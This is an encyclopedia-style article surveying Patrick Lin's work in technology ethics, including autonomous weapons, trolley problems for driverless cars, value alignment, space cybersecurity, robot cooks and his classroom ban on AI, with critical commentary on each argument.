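Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, had argued that using autonomous robots in war is immoral because nobody, whether programmer, commander or machine, could be responsible for the robots' war crimes. Lin and colleagues reply that military robots would have what the literature calls a "slave morality". Such a robot may choose the means to its goals and learn better means, but it never chooses the goals. They therefore consider the robot a tool, and hold officers responsible for the tools they choose. If the officer could not have known about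 a fault, the programmer or manufacturer is to blame. This argument requires that the robot can never overwrite the laws of war in its program.

This gives a court someone to blame, but it doesn't show that the blame is fair. In their introduction, Lin, Abney and Bekey say that nobody can predict with reasonable certainty what a learning robot will learn, since otherwise engineers would simply program it in. An officer might then have to answer for a choice he could not foresee, made by a machine he did not design, which is close to Sparrow's worry. The three seem to recognize this difficulty, because they later write that simply naming the commanding officer may oversimplify matters.

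### Acceptable risk

The reply to Sparrow is part of a wider framework for deciding when a risk is acceptable. The framework's five factors are consent, informed consent, the affected population, the seriousness of the harm and its probability. Civilians in a war zone never agreed to the robots, but the authors argue that the laws of war give them no right to know the risks they face and only require armies to try to minimise the harm. Soldiers have no general right to safety from their own side's weapons. The authors conclude that the morality of deployment does not depend on informed consent, so it depends mostly on whether robots would endanger civilians more than human soldiers do.

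That is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because nobody knows exactly what mistakes a new kind of robot will make until it has made them. Lin, Abney and Bekey call this the first-generation problem. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon in the South African army malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers on its own side. They propose long, realistic testing in stages, beginning in places without people. They would accept deployment as soon as the tests indicated that the robots' mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's.

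But they worry most about whether a robot can tell civilians from fighters, and a test range without people seems a poor place to examine that. They are also less hopeful in the chapter on technical challenges than in the one on risk. In the technical chapter, they accept that battlefields differ from test sites, that a robot's program may have millions of lines of code, and that users keep finding errors in ordinary software after its release.

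### Objections and conclusions

Asaro, Sparrow and Sharkey had objected that robots would make wars easier to start, because a leader who risks fewer soldiers faces less political backlash. Lin and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would count against armour and battlefield medicine. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every reduction in casualties is bad, but the critics don't have to hold that view. An army of machines might prevent most of one side's casualties, whereas better armour saves only some soldiers, so the machines could have a much larger effect on politicians.

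Sharkey also suspected that armed forces might cite the ethicists as justification and then carry on regardless. The authors thought this would be fairly easy to spot, though perhaps too late to help the people harmed. They suggested measuring an organisation's commitment by how much it spends on robot ethics, and by that measure $90,000 shows little commitment.

Their eight conclusions are more cautious than the report's enthusiastic opening. The authors think it is sensible to aim for robots that behave at least as ethically as human soldiers, but they say even this presents "daunting challenges". They recommend rigorous testing, a better balance between secrecy and disclosure, a hybrid approach to programming and a clearer chain of responsibility. They propose the laws of war as the interim standard. They also want fuller study of the risks and expect accidents to continue.

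Lin, Abney and Bekey treated target discrimination as one of the most urgent problems and listed some ways around it. Armies could confine lethal robots to "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably fled. They could also restrict the robots to shooting at weapons and other machines, omit any self-defence mechanism so that the robots can hold their fire, or begin with non-lethal weapons. The three did not recommend a moratorium, because most of the dangers did not seem imminent enough to them and they thought the ethical work could proceed alongside the engineering, as Lin had argued for nanotechnology.

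Some critics reject the whole approach and hold that robots should never make lethal decisions. Abney called them "complete abolitionists". He told Kahmann that the group instead argued that a robot should have the capacity to kill only if it passed a set of tests. It would have to avoid killing civilians, understand the rules of war and be very unlikely to fall under terrorists' control. But abolitionists would presumably object even to a robot that passed, so Abney's answer does little to resolve the disagreement.

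Lin said his group sometimes heard a more practical complaint, that spending public money on ethical guidelines for self-thinking robots was fanciful, especially in a recession. He replied that it is easier to regulate military robots before anyone has deployed them, and that "being early is really the only feasible option." This argument is stronger for robots than it was for nanotechnology, because the machines already existed. The United States had reportedly sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan by 2007, and South Korea had a sentry robot that could fire its weapon autonomously.

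### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Lin encountered the abolitionist argument again in Geneva. Lloyd reports that he spent a week there during his 2013–14 sabbatical with experts whom the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had convened to discuss autonomous military systems. In *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, UNIDIR thanks him as a member of its expert group.

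In May 2014 Human Rights Watch (2014) told a UN meeting that robots could not feel compassion, which restrains people from killing, and that letting machines make life-and-death decisions shocks many people's conscience. It appealed to the Martens Clause, a principle from the 1899 Hague Convention under which war must respect the laws of humanity and the public conscience. Lin examined this reasoning at another UN meeting on 16 April 2015. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch spoke in the same session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*.

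In *The right to life and the Martens Clause*, Lin (2015) suggested that the critics' real concern was human dignity, which in their view requires accountability, remedy and respect. He thought that assigning a responsible party might be enough to provide accountability and make compensation possible, but that this could be unfair to that party. The 2008 reply to Sparrow would have been better if it had acknowledged this possible unfairness.

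The requirement of respect is harder for a machine to meet, since a computer doesn't understand what it means to kill somebody. Lin answered that few soldiers reflect on this each time they pull a trigger, and that nobody expects a bullet, a guided missile or a dog to be respectful. The bullet is a weak comparison, because a person has already decided whom to shoot, and the abolitionists object to machines making that decision. Lin also made a better suggestion, that the people who design and deploy the weapon might do the moral reflection earlier, but he admitted that this would be hard to put into practice and enforce.

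Lin took dignity seriously. In 2006 the German courts had struck down a law that allowed the military to shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because it treated the passengers as objects and numbers. Lin used the case to show that putting dignity above security is not absurd, and observed that a computer handles everything as numbers. He also offered the critics a new argument, that autonomous weapons might be too accurate, inflicting so many fatal wounds that they exceed humanitarian guidelines. In the naval report, by contrast, precision was one of the attractions.

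Lin neither supported nor opposed a ban. He asked for clearer concepts, because without them appeals to dignity become a "yuck" factor, like the reaction people once had to blood transfusions. Governments have not settled the question since. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that UN talks in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that the 128 countries taking part will keep talking until 2028.

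### Robot ethics beyond the military, and enhancement

The naval report had already mentioned robots that care for the elderly, teach or do domestic work. Lin, Abney and Bekey turned to robots in society more generally in a 2011 article, "Robot Ethics: Mapping the Issues for a Mechanized World", and a 2012 MIT Press book, *Robot Ethics: The Social and Ethical Implications of Robotics*. Kahmann calls the three men its authors, but Lin's UN biography describes him as the lead editor. A successor, *Robot Ethics 2.0*, came out in 2017.

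Lin also continued to work on human enhancement. He prepared a talk for a November 2007 conference, "Superman vs. Frankenstein's Monster", on technologies such as a military exoskeleton that would let its wearer leap over walls. His 2009 report with Allhoff consisted of 25 questions and answers. *Enhanced Warfighters: Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2013), written with funding from the Greenwall Foundation, combined the subject with his military work.

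Lin told Lloyd that the US Air Force already required some pilots on long missions to take amphetamines, which were illegal for everyone else. He wanted to know about the risk of addiction and whether the pilots could still think clearly. In the naval report, he and his colleagues had listed fatigue, which the amphetamines were meant to counter, among the reasons for replacing soldiers with robots.

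## Stanford, driverless cars and AI judgment calls, 2013 to 2018

Lin spent his 2013–14 sabbatical at Stanford University as a visiting associate professor in the School of Engineering, where he worked with its Center for Automotive Research. He was also an affiliate scholar at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). Driverless cars became his standard example of a machine that has to make moral choices.

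Affiliate scholars are professors in law, computer science or a related field whom Stanford CIS selects for a formal two-year association (*Become an Affiliate*). The posts are unpaid, and applicants must propose a specific project (*CIS Seeks Affiliates and Fellows 2014-2016*). *CIS Affiliates 2012-2014 Announced* (2012) lists Lin, so his affiliation began before the sabbatical. He still held it several years later.

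Lloyd reports that during the sabbatical Lin gave ethics advice to Google, Tesla, Nissan and the insurer State Farm, among others. He also worked with Ford. He couldn't talk about specific discussions, but in an interview that CIS excerpts in *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car*, he said that some carmakers "simply deny that ethics is a real problem" while making ethical judgment calls all the time. The work probably required confidentiality, which is in some tension with his main advice to the industry, to make the ethics programming in cars transparent.

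His other affiliations in these years included the University of Notre Dame, the World Economic Forum's council on AI and robotics, the Foundation for Responsible Robotics and the 100-Year Study on AI, according to a National Academy of Engineering biography. He was also a visiting senior research fellow at Charles Sturt University, where his former co-editor Weckert had worked, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Lin, by then a full professor, won Cal Poly's Distinguished Scholarship Award for 2016–17, according to the California State University.

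Two publications from this period continued Lin's earlier work. *Robot Ethics 2.0* (Oxford University Press, 2017) followed the 2012 *Robot Ethics*, with Abney again as co-editor and Ryan Jenkins replacing Bekey. *Ethics of Hacking Back* was a 2016 report for the National Science Foundation. Hacking back means responding to a cyberattack by breaking into the attacker's computers, which raises the question of whether a victim may do what would otherwise be a crime. Lloyd mentions a $500,000 grant from the foundation related to Lin's work with the Red Cross on cyberwarfare and the laws of war, and the report probably grew out of that grant.

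### Why braking is not enough

Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, first considers the obvious engineering responses to an emergency, which are to brake or hand control back to the driver. Hard braking can be dangerous on a wet road or with a truck close behind. Handing back control can take too long. In some simulator experiments, drivers who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to understand what was happening around them, while a typical accident allows one or two. Some crashes are also unavoidable, as when a pedestrian darts out in front of a moving car. Lin concludes that a car meant for more than a limited set of highways needs both crash-avoidance and crash-optimization, which is a way to choose the collision that will probably do the least harm.

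The car then has to choose what to hit. If its makers want to protect the people inside, it should steer towards the lighter of two vehicles. If they want to protect everyone else, it should steer towards the heavier one, or towards a Volvo, because Volvos have a reputation for surviving crashes. Either way, the program systematically singles out one class of road user, and Lin compares this to a military targeting algorithm. The comparison is somewhat loaded, because a weapon seeks out its target, whereas the car would hit the Volvo only if it had to hit something. But he is right that Volvo owners would face extra risk only because they cared about safety.

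Lin makes the same point with two motorcyclists, a case that the transport researcher Noah Goodall has also used. A car is about to crash and can swerve into either rider, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. That rider is more likely to survive, so a program that minimises harm will steer into him, and he is penalised for having been responsible. Lin adds that some riders might stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets. This seems unlikely, since ordinary falls are a far greater danger to riders, but the unfairness remains. Someone might prefer to hit the rider without a helmet because he was reckless, but that is also an argument about what people deserve, so counting injuries isn't enough to decide the case.

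If a driverless car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman, many people would spare the girl. Lin objects that the professional code of the IEEE, an engineers' association with more than 430,000 members, forbids discrimination by age. But a car programmed not to choose would hit both, and choosing at random would ignore any reasons for sparing one over the other.

Human drivers face such choices too, but they have only a second or so to react, and the law seldom treats a panicked swerve as a crime. Programmers make these decisions in advance, perhaps by a year. Lin imagines a driverless car waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. The car detects that a truck is about to hit it from behind and turns out of the way, as programmed, and the truck hits the children instead. Lin suggests that a court could treat this as premeditated homicide if the programmer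 foresaw it, or as gross negligence if not.

That looks too harsh. Bryant Walker Smith (2015), in *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, observes that airbags and electronic stability control also involve safety trade-offs. Their designers know that a device which saves many people may hurt a few, and nobody calls them murderers. Lin was more tentative at a dinner during the 2016 Los Angeles Auto Show, where he called a programmed collision premeditated but said that "this is all untested law", as Nusca (2016) reports in *Can You Crash An Autonomous Car Ethically?*

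### The school bus

The chapter's most detailed example tests consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best results. Your car is driving you along a cliff when a school bus comes round the corner, partly in your lane. It carries 28 children and a driver, so a collision would endanger 30 people, including you. The car can brake and hit the bus, or drive off the cliff, which will certainly kill you and nobody else.

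If the 30 people in a collision have an average one in three chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 10 (30 × 1/3), compared with one if the car leaves the road. A consequentialist who counts every life equally would therefore program the car to go over the cliff. At an average chance of one in 30, both choices have an expected toll of one death. Below that, the same consequentialist would have the car stay on the road and hit the bus.

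Lin then replaces the bus with a car carrying five people, so six are at risk and going over the cliff minimizes expected deaths only if the risk exceeds one in six. He calculates 0.6 expected deaths and says the car should stay on the road, but he has changed the odds to one in ten while calling them "the same". At the one-in-three risk he used for the bus, the expected number of deaths is two, so the car should still go over the cliff. The slip doesn't damage his method, but it shows how heavily the decision depends on a probability that the car would have to estimate almost instantly.

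Lin argues that even correct arithmetic doesn't settle the matter. The car would be choosing the cliff for a passenger who may not have known it could, and he calls such a sacrifice "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not." The passenger might also value his own life above the other 29, or reject consequentialism altogether. In an interview excerpted in *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?*, Lin said he wouldn't want his own car to sacrifice his life for one or two others, but that protecting it regardless of the number of victims "seems plain wrong."

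Lin asks manufacturers to debate these choices publicly and explain them before anyone buys the car. That would address the passenger's consent but would reduce sales, because most consumers say they approve of cars that put other people first but don't want to own one. It would do much less for the children on the bus, who had no part in the purchase. Lin recognises that bystanders could also become victims and says that industry should educate them about this, but informing them of the risk doesn't mean they have consented to it.

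### Are the dilemmas a distraction?

Many of these cases resemble the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In Lin's version, a careless human driver is about to hit five pedestrians when the car's safety system takes over and swerves, killing a sixth. If killing is worse than letting people die, the manufacturer might have been in a better legal position if the system had done nothing.

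Complaints about such examples began early. The Atlantic published Lin's article "The Ethics of Autonomous Cars" on 8 October 2013. Two days later, Brad Templeton posted *Enough with the Trolley problem, already* on his blog. He thought the situations would be so rare that it was reasonable not to wait for an answer. He also thought swerving was a poor solution, because developers would never test a car on pavements or in oncoming lanes as carefully as in its own lane.

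In Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016), Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's parent company Alphabet, says that his team's cars had never faced a trolley problem in millions of miles. If they did, it would usually mean that the car had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier. The answer was "almost always" to brake, because the sensors are most reliable at detecting what is directly ahead and the car can control braking more precisely than swerving. This is good engineering advice. Lin's examples of wet roads and tailgaters show only that it has exceptions, which Chatham's "almost" already allows for.

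Lin replies that the critics misunderstand the examples' purpose. An artificial crash isolates one or two moral assumptions, such as whether numbers matter, so that people can examine them separately. He compares this to scientists sending spiders into orbit to learn how weak gravity affects their webs, and says it would be silly to object that no spiders live there.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), the philosopher Geoff Keeling defends a similar view by analogy with the ideal gas law, which describes real gases fairly well even though none of them is ideal. In Keeling's own example, a motorcyclist skids towards a crowd. A car could save the crowd by ramming the motorcyclist, but most people would presumably not require it to. If so, minimising harm can't be the only thing that matters, whether or not such a skid ever happens.

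Heather Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, challenges Lin by name. She agrees that philosophers design trolley cases to test intuitions, but denies that this makes them suitable for cars. A bystander at the switch makes one decision and knows what will follow, whereas a driverless car makes a long sequence of decisions with incomplete information, each depending on probabilities about what is around it and what will happen next. If the car learns by trial and reward, its engineers would have to put it through a dilemma hundreds or thousands of times, and they would first have to specify the right answer, which philosophers have never agreed on.

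Keeling's answer to the point about uncertainty is persuasive. A car that weighs uncertain outcomes still needs a measure of how bad each one is, and trolley cases are about how to value outcomes. Roff's last point even supports Lin, who argues in his chapter that engineers can't discover values by science and that people have to stipulate them. Her recommendation to examine the objectives that engineers choose for the car is also close to his. They differ more over which effects to examine. Roff wants more attention to effects that cases about swerving cars reveal little about, for example whether delivery by driverless car would leave poor districts even further behind.

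Smith's objection is harder to answer. He accepts that dilemmas are relevant but thinks people have exaggerated their importance compared with the tens of thousands of deaths on American roads every year. Automated cars may eventually reduce that number, but there will be fatal mistakes along the way, so he thinks the basic ethical question is how safe is safe enough. Lin's defence shows that thought experiments are legitimate, but it doesn't show that they deserve so much public attention. He partly concedes this in *Modern variations on the 'Trolley Problem' meme*, where he calls the trolley problem a great teaching tool for engineers but says its fame can "shield you from considering a wider range of dilemmas".

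### The middle of the lane

Lin's best reply is an example without a crash. A driverless car is in the middle lane of a highway, between a large truck and a small car. It can stay exactly in the centre of its lane, move away from the truck, or give the small car more room because its occupants are more vulnerable. Lin thinks an engineer could defend any of these choices.

He took the example from Goodall's 2016 paper, *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. Goodall worried that the trolley problem could marginalise the whole field if the public came to think it was the only ethical problem with driverless cars. Goodall would rather treat driving as risk management, multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability. A car that always edges away from trucks slightly increases the risk to small cars, whose drivers never agreed to it. Over millions of miles,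 that becomes a few more small-car crashes.

This answers the charge of unrealism, since cars routinely pass trucks. It also matters in practice now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. But it suggests that Lin didn't need most of his fatal scenarios involving cliffs and grandmothers, at least when talking to engineers.

### Right, wrong and gray

In *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018), an essay for the think tank New America, Lin applied the lesson to AI in general. He defines AI as a computational system that automates decisions with the appearance of intelligence. He calls some of its decisions right, meaning only that nobody has a real problem with them. Others are wrong because of a programming error, an unexpected interaction between complex systems, or someone feeding the system inputs that trick it. The rest are judgment calls, neither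 clearly right nor clearly wrong, and he calls this area the moral gray space.

His main example besides the car is the navigation app Waze, which generally sends drivers by the fastest route. If that route has more junctions, left turns and pedestrians, it may be more dangerous, and the driver hasn't knowingly accepted the extra risk. The app can also send streams of cars through quiet streets where children play.

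Waze could try to keep drivers out of danger by avoiding neighbourhoods with high recorded crime. But heavy policing of minority areas can inflate those records, and shops that are already struggling would lose passing customers. If the company ignored the data to avoid discriminating, it might be liable for sending someone into a danger it could have predicted. Lin observes that developers who make such choices for large numbers of people are making public policy, often without realising it.

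Lin's definition of a right decision depends more on controversy than on correctness. Sending drivers by the fastest route presumably counted as right until residents began to complain, and then it became gray, though the route was the same. Lin says he is setting aside whether a decision is objectively right, but a company could then escape the gray space by keeping its choices quiet, which is the opposite of what he wants.

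Some judgment calls are less open than others. In an interview excerpted in *Automated cars and AI*, Lin suggested that whoever introduces a new risk, such as a robot car, should perhaps bear most of it. It therefore wouldn't be unreasonable to put a cyclist's safety above the driver's. On that principle, there is a fairly good reason for the car in the middle lane to leave more room for a cyclist than for a truck. The New America essay calls for developers to disclose and defend their choices but gives little guidance on how to make them, and this principle would have been a useful addition.

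### Value alignment

Lin brought the idea of the gray space to researchers working on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and actions fit human values. *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop* (Perry, 2017) lists him in the programme of a meeting in Long Beach, California, on 10 December 2017, for a very brief talk called "Moral gray spaces" in a session on whose values AI should adopt.

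On 3 February 2018, Lin was an invited speaker at the AI, Ethics and Society conference, where his talk was titled "AI Decisions, Risk, and Ethics: Beyond Value Alignment". According to the abstract in AIES's *Invited Talks* (2018), giving AI good values might not help as much as people expect, because good values can conflict with one another and there may be no right answer or even broad agreement. He again used lane positioning and navigation as examples, and described such hard cases as potential limits in the study of AI ethics.

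The day before, Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT had presented the Moral Machine, an online game that had collected 40 million decisions about driverless-car dilemmas from three million people. They hoped the results could help progress towards globally acceptable principles for machines. The computer scientist Robin Hill later objected that averaging people's opinions describes what they think but doesn't show what is right. Lin's abstract suggests a further difficulty, since a survey can find the most popular answer to a judgment call without making the other answers less defensible.

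Alignment researchers knew that values can conflict, and the Long Beach programme included the question of who should decide when that happens. A well-aligned system might handle a judgment call much as a sensible person does, by choosing one of the defensible options and giving its reasons. If that is good enough for people, it isn't obvious why it should count as a limit on alignment. Lin's argument is stronger against anyone who expects good values to produce one correct answer every time, and an engineer who has to put one number into a car's software could easily come to expect that.

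## Space, policing, kitchens and present-day AI, 2018 to 2026

Lin remains a full professor at Cal Poly and director of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group. Since 2018 he has advised several American security and space bodies. In April 2020 he joined a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to Cal Poly's *Ethics Professor Patrick Lin Joins Artificial Intelligence Task Force*. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Andrew Moore, then head of AI at Google Cloud, chaired the task force. CNAS's *Dr. Patrick Lin* lists Lin and Heather Roff, who had criticised his use of trolley problems, as co-authors of an item on the ethics of AI research.

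In June 2024 Lin was serving on the Users' Advisory Group of the US National Space Council. A newer biography from CETE-P, the Prague ethics project, lists that as a former post. According to the biography, his current affiliations include Stanford Law School, the Czech Academy of Sciences, the World Economic Forum, Microsoft Research and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. He has held a Fulbright post at the University of Iceland, where he worked on conflicts in the Arctic.

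### The group today

Ryan Jenkins, who joined in 2015, is now associate director of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, and Keith Abney is its senior fellow. The group also lists eleven fellows and nine external fellows. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded more of its selected reports than any other body. The Defense Department and CASMI, a Northwestern University centre for the safety of machine intelligence, have also provided funding.

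The group's best-known claim dates from 2021, when Tanner wrote in *Sleepwalking Into Our Future*, a Cal Poly Magazine article, that the university was home to North America's largest cluster of technology ethicists "grounded in philosophy or moral theory". The qualification matters because it leaves out the lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists who study the same questions. Cal Poly put the core at six to eight researchers in another article, but neither article gives figures for other universities.

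### Attacks in outer space

The group uses the name "frontier ethics" for its work on norms and governance in places that technology is opening up, such as the Arctic and outer space. A two-year, $300,000 NSF grant, which Cal Poly described as the foundation's first for space cybersecurity, funded its main report on the subject. Lin, Abney and Jenkins wrote the report with two computing specialists and Kira Abercromby, an aerospace engineer who had worked on orbital debris at NASA.

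Card payments, stock exchanges and mobile calls all depend on the exact timing that GPS satellites provide. In *Outer Space Cyberattacks*, Lin, Abney and colleagues (2024) found that public discussion of attacks on space systems usually covered only a couple of generic cases, in which somebody hacks a satellite or jams or fakes its signals. Attackers keep inventing new methods, so a defender who has prepared only for those cases is likely to be surprised. Governments may have longer, classified lists of possible attacks, but outside experts can't examine or add to them.

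The paper identifies seven causes of the problem, including space debris. Blowing up a satellite scatters fragments that can hit anyone's spacecraft, including the attacker's, so a rational state would probably rather hack an enemy satellite than shoot at it.

To help people imagine more cases, the authors built a taxonomy called the ICARUS matrix, for "Imagining Cyberattacks to Anticipate Risks Unique to Space". It can generate more than four million prompts, which people must then develop into scenarios. The total is so large because combinations multiply quickly. Five lists of 21 items, for instance, would give 4,084,101 ways to pick one item from each. Many of the prompts are presumably near-duplicates or make little sense. The authors briefly describe 42 scenarios and include questions to help readers develop them.

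A real attack shows how the elements can vary. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it reportedly attacked Viasat, an American company, to cut off satellite internet there. The attacker was a state seeking to disrupt communications, and its targets were modems and routers on the ground, which the report classes as the "user segment" of a space system. This broke the links to and from the satellite, although nobody had attacked the satellite itself.

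In one of the authors' examples, a hacker takes over the water system inside a spacecraft and sprays a digital control system until it is ruined. The authors count this as a cyberattack because it begins with hacking, even though water does the damage. An engineer who had secured only the control system's own software could easily miss the danger, because the attack comes through the water system.

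Lin's old comparison with counterterrorism fits this work better than it fitted nanoethics, because satellites exist and people have already attacked space systems. Publishing new ideas for attacks may also help attackers, but if those attackers are as inventive as the authors believe, defenders probably gain more.

### Police and soldiers

The NSF also funded the group's work on predictive policing, in which software uses past data to forecast crime. Jenkins, Lin and Abney worked with researchers at the University of Florida and planned to publish recommendations for police and computer scientists by 2023. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group lists two NSF-funded reports on the subject, a research roadmap and a framework for evaluating software that manages police patrols by location. The main finding Jenkins described to Tanner was that surprisingly little has been written about the ethics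 of policing, although people have written about military ethics for at least 2,000 years.

Critics fear that such software will reinforce racism, invade privacy and deepen distrust of the police. Lin explained the danger of racism with an example from hiring. If a company that used to discriminate trains an AI on records of its best past employees, the AI will carry the discrimination forward. He complained that many applications of AI amount to "doing ethics by statistics".

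The warning about data is sound, but a police department without the software still has to decide where to send patrols, and its officers may base that decision on the same biased records. By the standard Lin's group had set for military robots, the question is whether the software makes the department's existing bias worse.

Lin also worried about non-lethal weapons. He told Tanner that studies show police are more likely to use force when they have a non-lethal option, because a taser makes it easier to escalate than to calm things down. This complicates the naval report's suggestion that armies begin with non-lethal robots, since a robot with a taser may kill fewer people by mistake but injure more.

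He objected more strongly to the active denial system, a large microwave gun that makes people feel as if their skin is burning. Armies might use it on a crowd at a checkpoint without being able to tell who is a combatant, though international law forbids them to target civilians. Lin said it "immediately seems unethical". That may be too quick, since it matters what the soldiers would do without the gun. If they would otherwise shoot, the crowd would surely prefer the microwaves.

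Lin told Tanner that superior technology alone doesn't win wars, and asked whether diplomacy or humanitarian aid might sometimes be more effective than better weapons and cost less.

His more recent military project is S.T.O.R.M. (SocioTechnical Operational Risk Management). John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, leads it with Jenkins and Lin. The university's *John Sullins awarded funding from the Department of Defense* (2024) gives the award as $499,527 over two years. Its project page, *The S.T.O.R.M. (SocioTechnical Operational Risk Management) Prototype Project*, gives $236,478, which may be only part of the award.

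The team built a prototype application for people running defense projects that involve AI. *Project STORM, Sociotechnical Operations Risk Management* (Sullins, 2025) explains that the application helps them work out how the department's responsible-AI toolkit and a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, apply to their project. The application is more practical than the naval report, which mostly gave recommendations. Its stated aim is to reduce ethical risk to an acceptable level, so it matters a lot who decides what is acceptable. If the person who wants the project approved makes that decision, the tool could become the kind of cover that Noel Sharkey warned about in 2008.

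### Robot cooks

The group's most interdisciplinary project is about AI kitchens and robot cooks. The National Science Foundation awarded Cal Poly a $700,000 grant for it. Restaurants already use robots to flip burgers, make sushi and mix cocktails, and AI can invent recipes from the ingredients a kitchen has in stock.

Lin discussed the possible effects of robot cooks in an essay for The Conversation, which Smithsonian magazine reprinted as *Robots Are Coming to the Kitchen*. He compared them to the microwave oven, which made it easy to heat a quick meal for one person but also meant that people could eat alone at their desks instead of going out and talking to somebody. Robot cooks could bring larger changes, both good and bad. They might cater to every allergy, reduce waste and spare people hours of peeling potatoes. They might also injure someone, put cooks out of work or reduce a culture's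 recipes to stereotypes. Children could lose a place to learn some chemistry and talk to their parents more comfortably than at the dining table, where Lin says conversation can feel like an interrogation.

Some of these losses would happen only if people stopped cooking, and Lin too readily assumes that people will stop if they don't have to cook. Plenty of people bake bread even though supermarkets sell it. The worry about work is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what families choose to do at home.

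Peña (2025), in *Robots in the Kitchen*, describes CloudChef, a startup that records a top chef making a dish and breaks the process into prompts that an employee can follow without knowing how to cook. The researchers call this "reverse adaptation", because the worker serves the automated process instead of the other way round. Daniel Story, a philosopher in the group, compares it to work in Amazon's warehouses, where it is efficient for workers to be interchangeable. Lin adds that restaurant jobs are a way into the economy, and Peña mentions that students, immigrants and single parents often start there.

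Story also considers what diners would lose. He told Peña that people enjoy a family meal partly because they know someone who loves them cooked it. In *Robot Kitchens, AI Cooks, and the Meaning of Food*, Story (2025) recalls eating pufferfish in Tokyo and making eye contact with the chef on whom his life depended. A robot might well prepare the fish more safely, but the diner would have no chef to make eye contact with.

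The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group planned three workshops in different parts of the world, because attitudes to food vary between cultures, and ended up with four. The first took place at Cal Poly in July 2023, the second at the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague in May 2024, and the third at the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life on 6–7 May 2025. Cal Poly invited experts from the Americas, Europe, Asia, the Middle East and Africa to the Vatican meeting.

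The fourth ran from 4 to 6 May 2026 at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In their announcement, the hosts observed that the earlier discussions had concentrated on North America and Europe, which hardly reflect the variety of global trends. Three of the university's staff organised the meeting, largely with local funding, although the university says Cal Poly's NSF grant paid for the launch barbecue. According to the university's *AI in the Kitchen* (2026), the participants discussed home cooking, hospitality and heritage, and finished with a tasting of bak kut teh, a pork rib soup.

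The project's main public finding so far seems to be Lin's map of benefits and risks, which he divides into creators and consumers, communities and cultures, and safety and responsibility. The map is a reasonable start for what he believes is the first study of its kind, but it can't show how likely any of these effects are. Restaurants that already use the machines would be a good place to study that.

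### AI in the classroom

Lin's fullest discussion of present-day AI is his explanation of why his students may not use it. *Why We’re Not Using AI in This Course, Despite Its Obvious Benefits* (Lin, 2025) is the first reading in his technology-ethics course and runs to more than 12,000 words. He posted it on 7 August 2025 so that other teachers could use it. His course has severe penalties for using AI, but he doesn't want to be "a cop in the classroom", and he hopes that students who understand the reasons will comply voluntarily. By explaining the rule, he discloses and defends a judgment call of his own, as he had asked developers to do in 2018.

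He begins with the benefits of AI, which saves time, helps people who write badly or can't draw, and might be company for somebody lonely. He also admits that nobody knows whether it will fizzle out or transform work. His main argument against using it in class is that a university is "a gym for your mind". A student who has AI write an essay doesn't learn to think, just as sending a robot to lift weights wouldn't make the student stronger. Skills also fade without practice, which he says is already happening to doctors and other professionals.

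A second argument is that language models produce plausible text with no built-in connection to truth, so somebody has to check it for errors. Checking every claim uses up the time the AI saved, while checking only the doubtful ones requires enough knowledge to recognise them. Students who have skipped learning the material can't do either well.

The argument about errors gets weaker as the models improve, and some of Lin's evidence is already out of date. He wrote that language models can't get basic maths right, but AI systems now prove research-level theorems. The gym argument doesn't have this problem, because the student gets no exercise even if a machine lifts the weights perfectly. Lin could have relied more on this argument and left out weaker claims, such as that using AI can change the brain in ways that resemble brain damage.

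He also answers students who expect AI to do most future work and think they will only need to know how to operate it. He replies that if this were true, employers could hire anyone, and a huge supply of interchangeable "AI wranglers" would earn miserable wages. He advises students to develop an authentic perspective that is hard to replace. His argument works against the extreme prediction that operating AI will be the only useful skill, but few people need to believe that. And if AI does take over most jobs, an authentic perspective may not protect many graduates.

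Lin concedes that streaming videos may use as much energy as AI does, but he argues that AI adds to a total that is already too high. The same is true of any new use of electricity, including an online course like his.

### Replies to the ban

Lin (2025) defended the policy later that month in *How to Justify an AI Ban in Your Classroom*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. He wrote that he isn't against AI in principle, but that many attempts to build it into philosophy courses seem gimmicky. For example, students who are asked to find the mistakes in an AI's essay can have a second AI do it. He preferred a total ban to a list of permitted uses because a simple rule is clearer and harder to abuse. He added that if universities think AI skills are vital, they should create courses to teach them.

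Several philosophers replied in the comments. Kenny Easwaran suggested that banning AI is like banning machines from a gym. Some gyms reasonably have only free weights, but a well-designed machine can exercise a muscle that is hard to reach otherwise. Michael Gorman thought a forklift was the better comparison. Both can be right, depending on the assignment. An AI that writes the essay is like a forklift, while one that raises objections for the student to answer is more like an exercise machine. Lin bans both uses, the second mainly because the line between them is hard to enforce.

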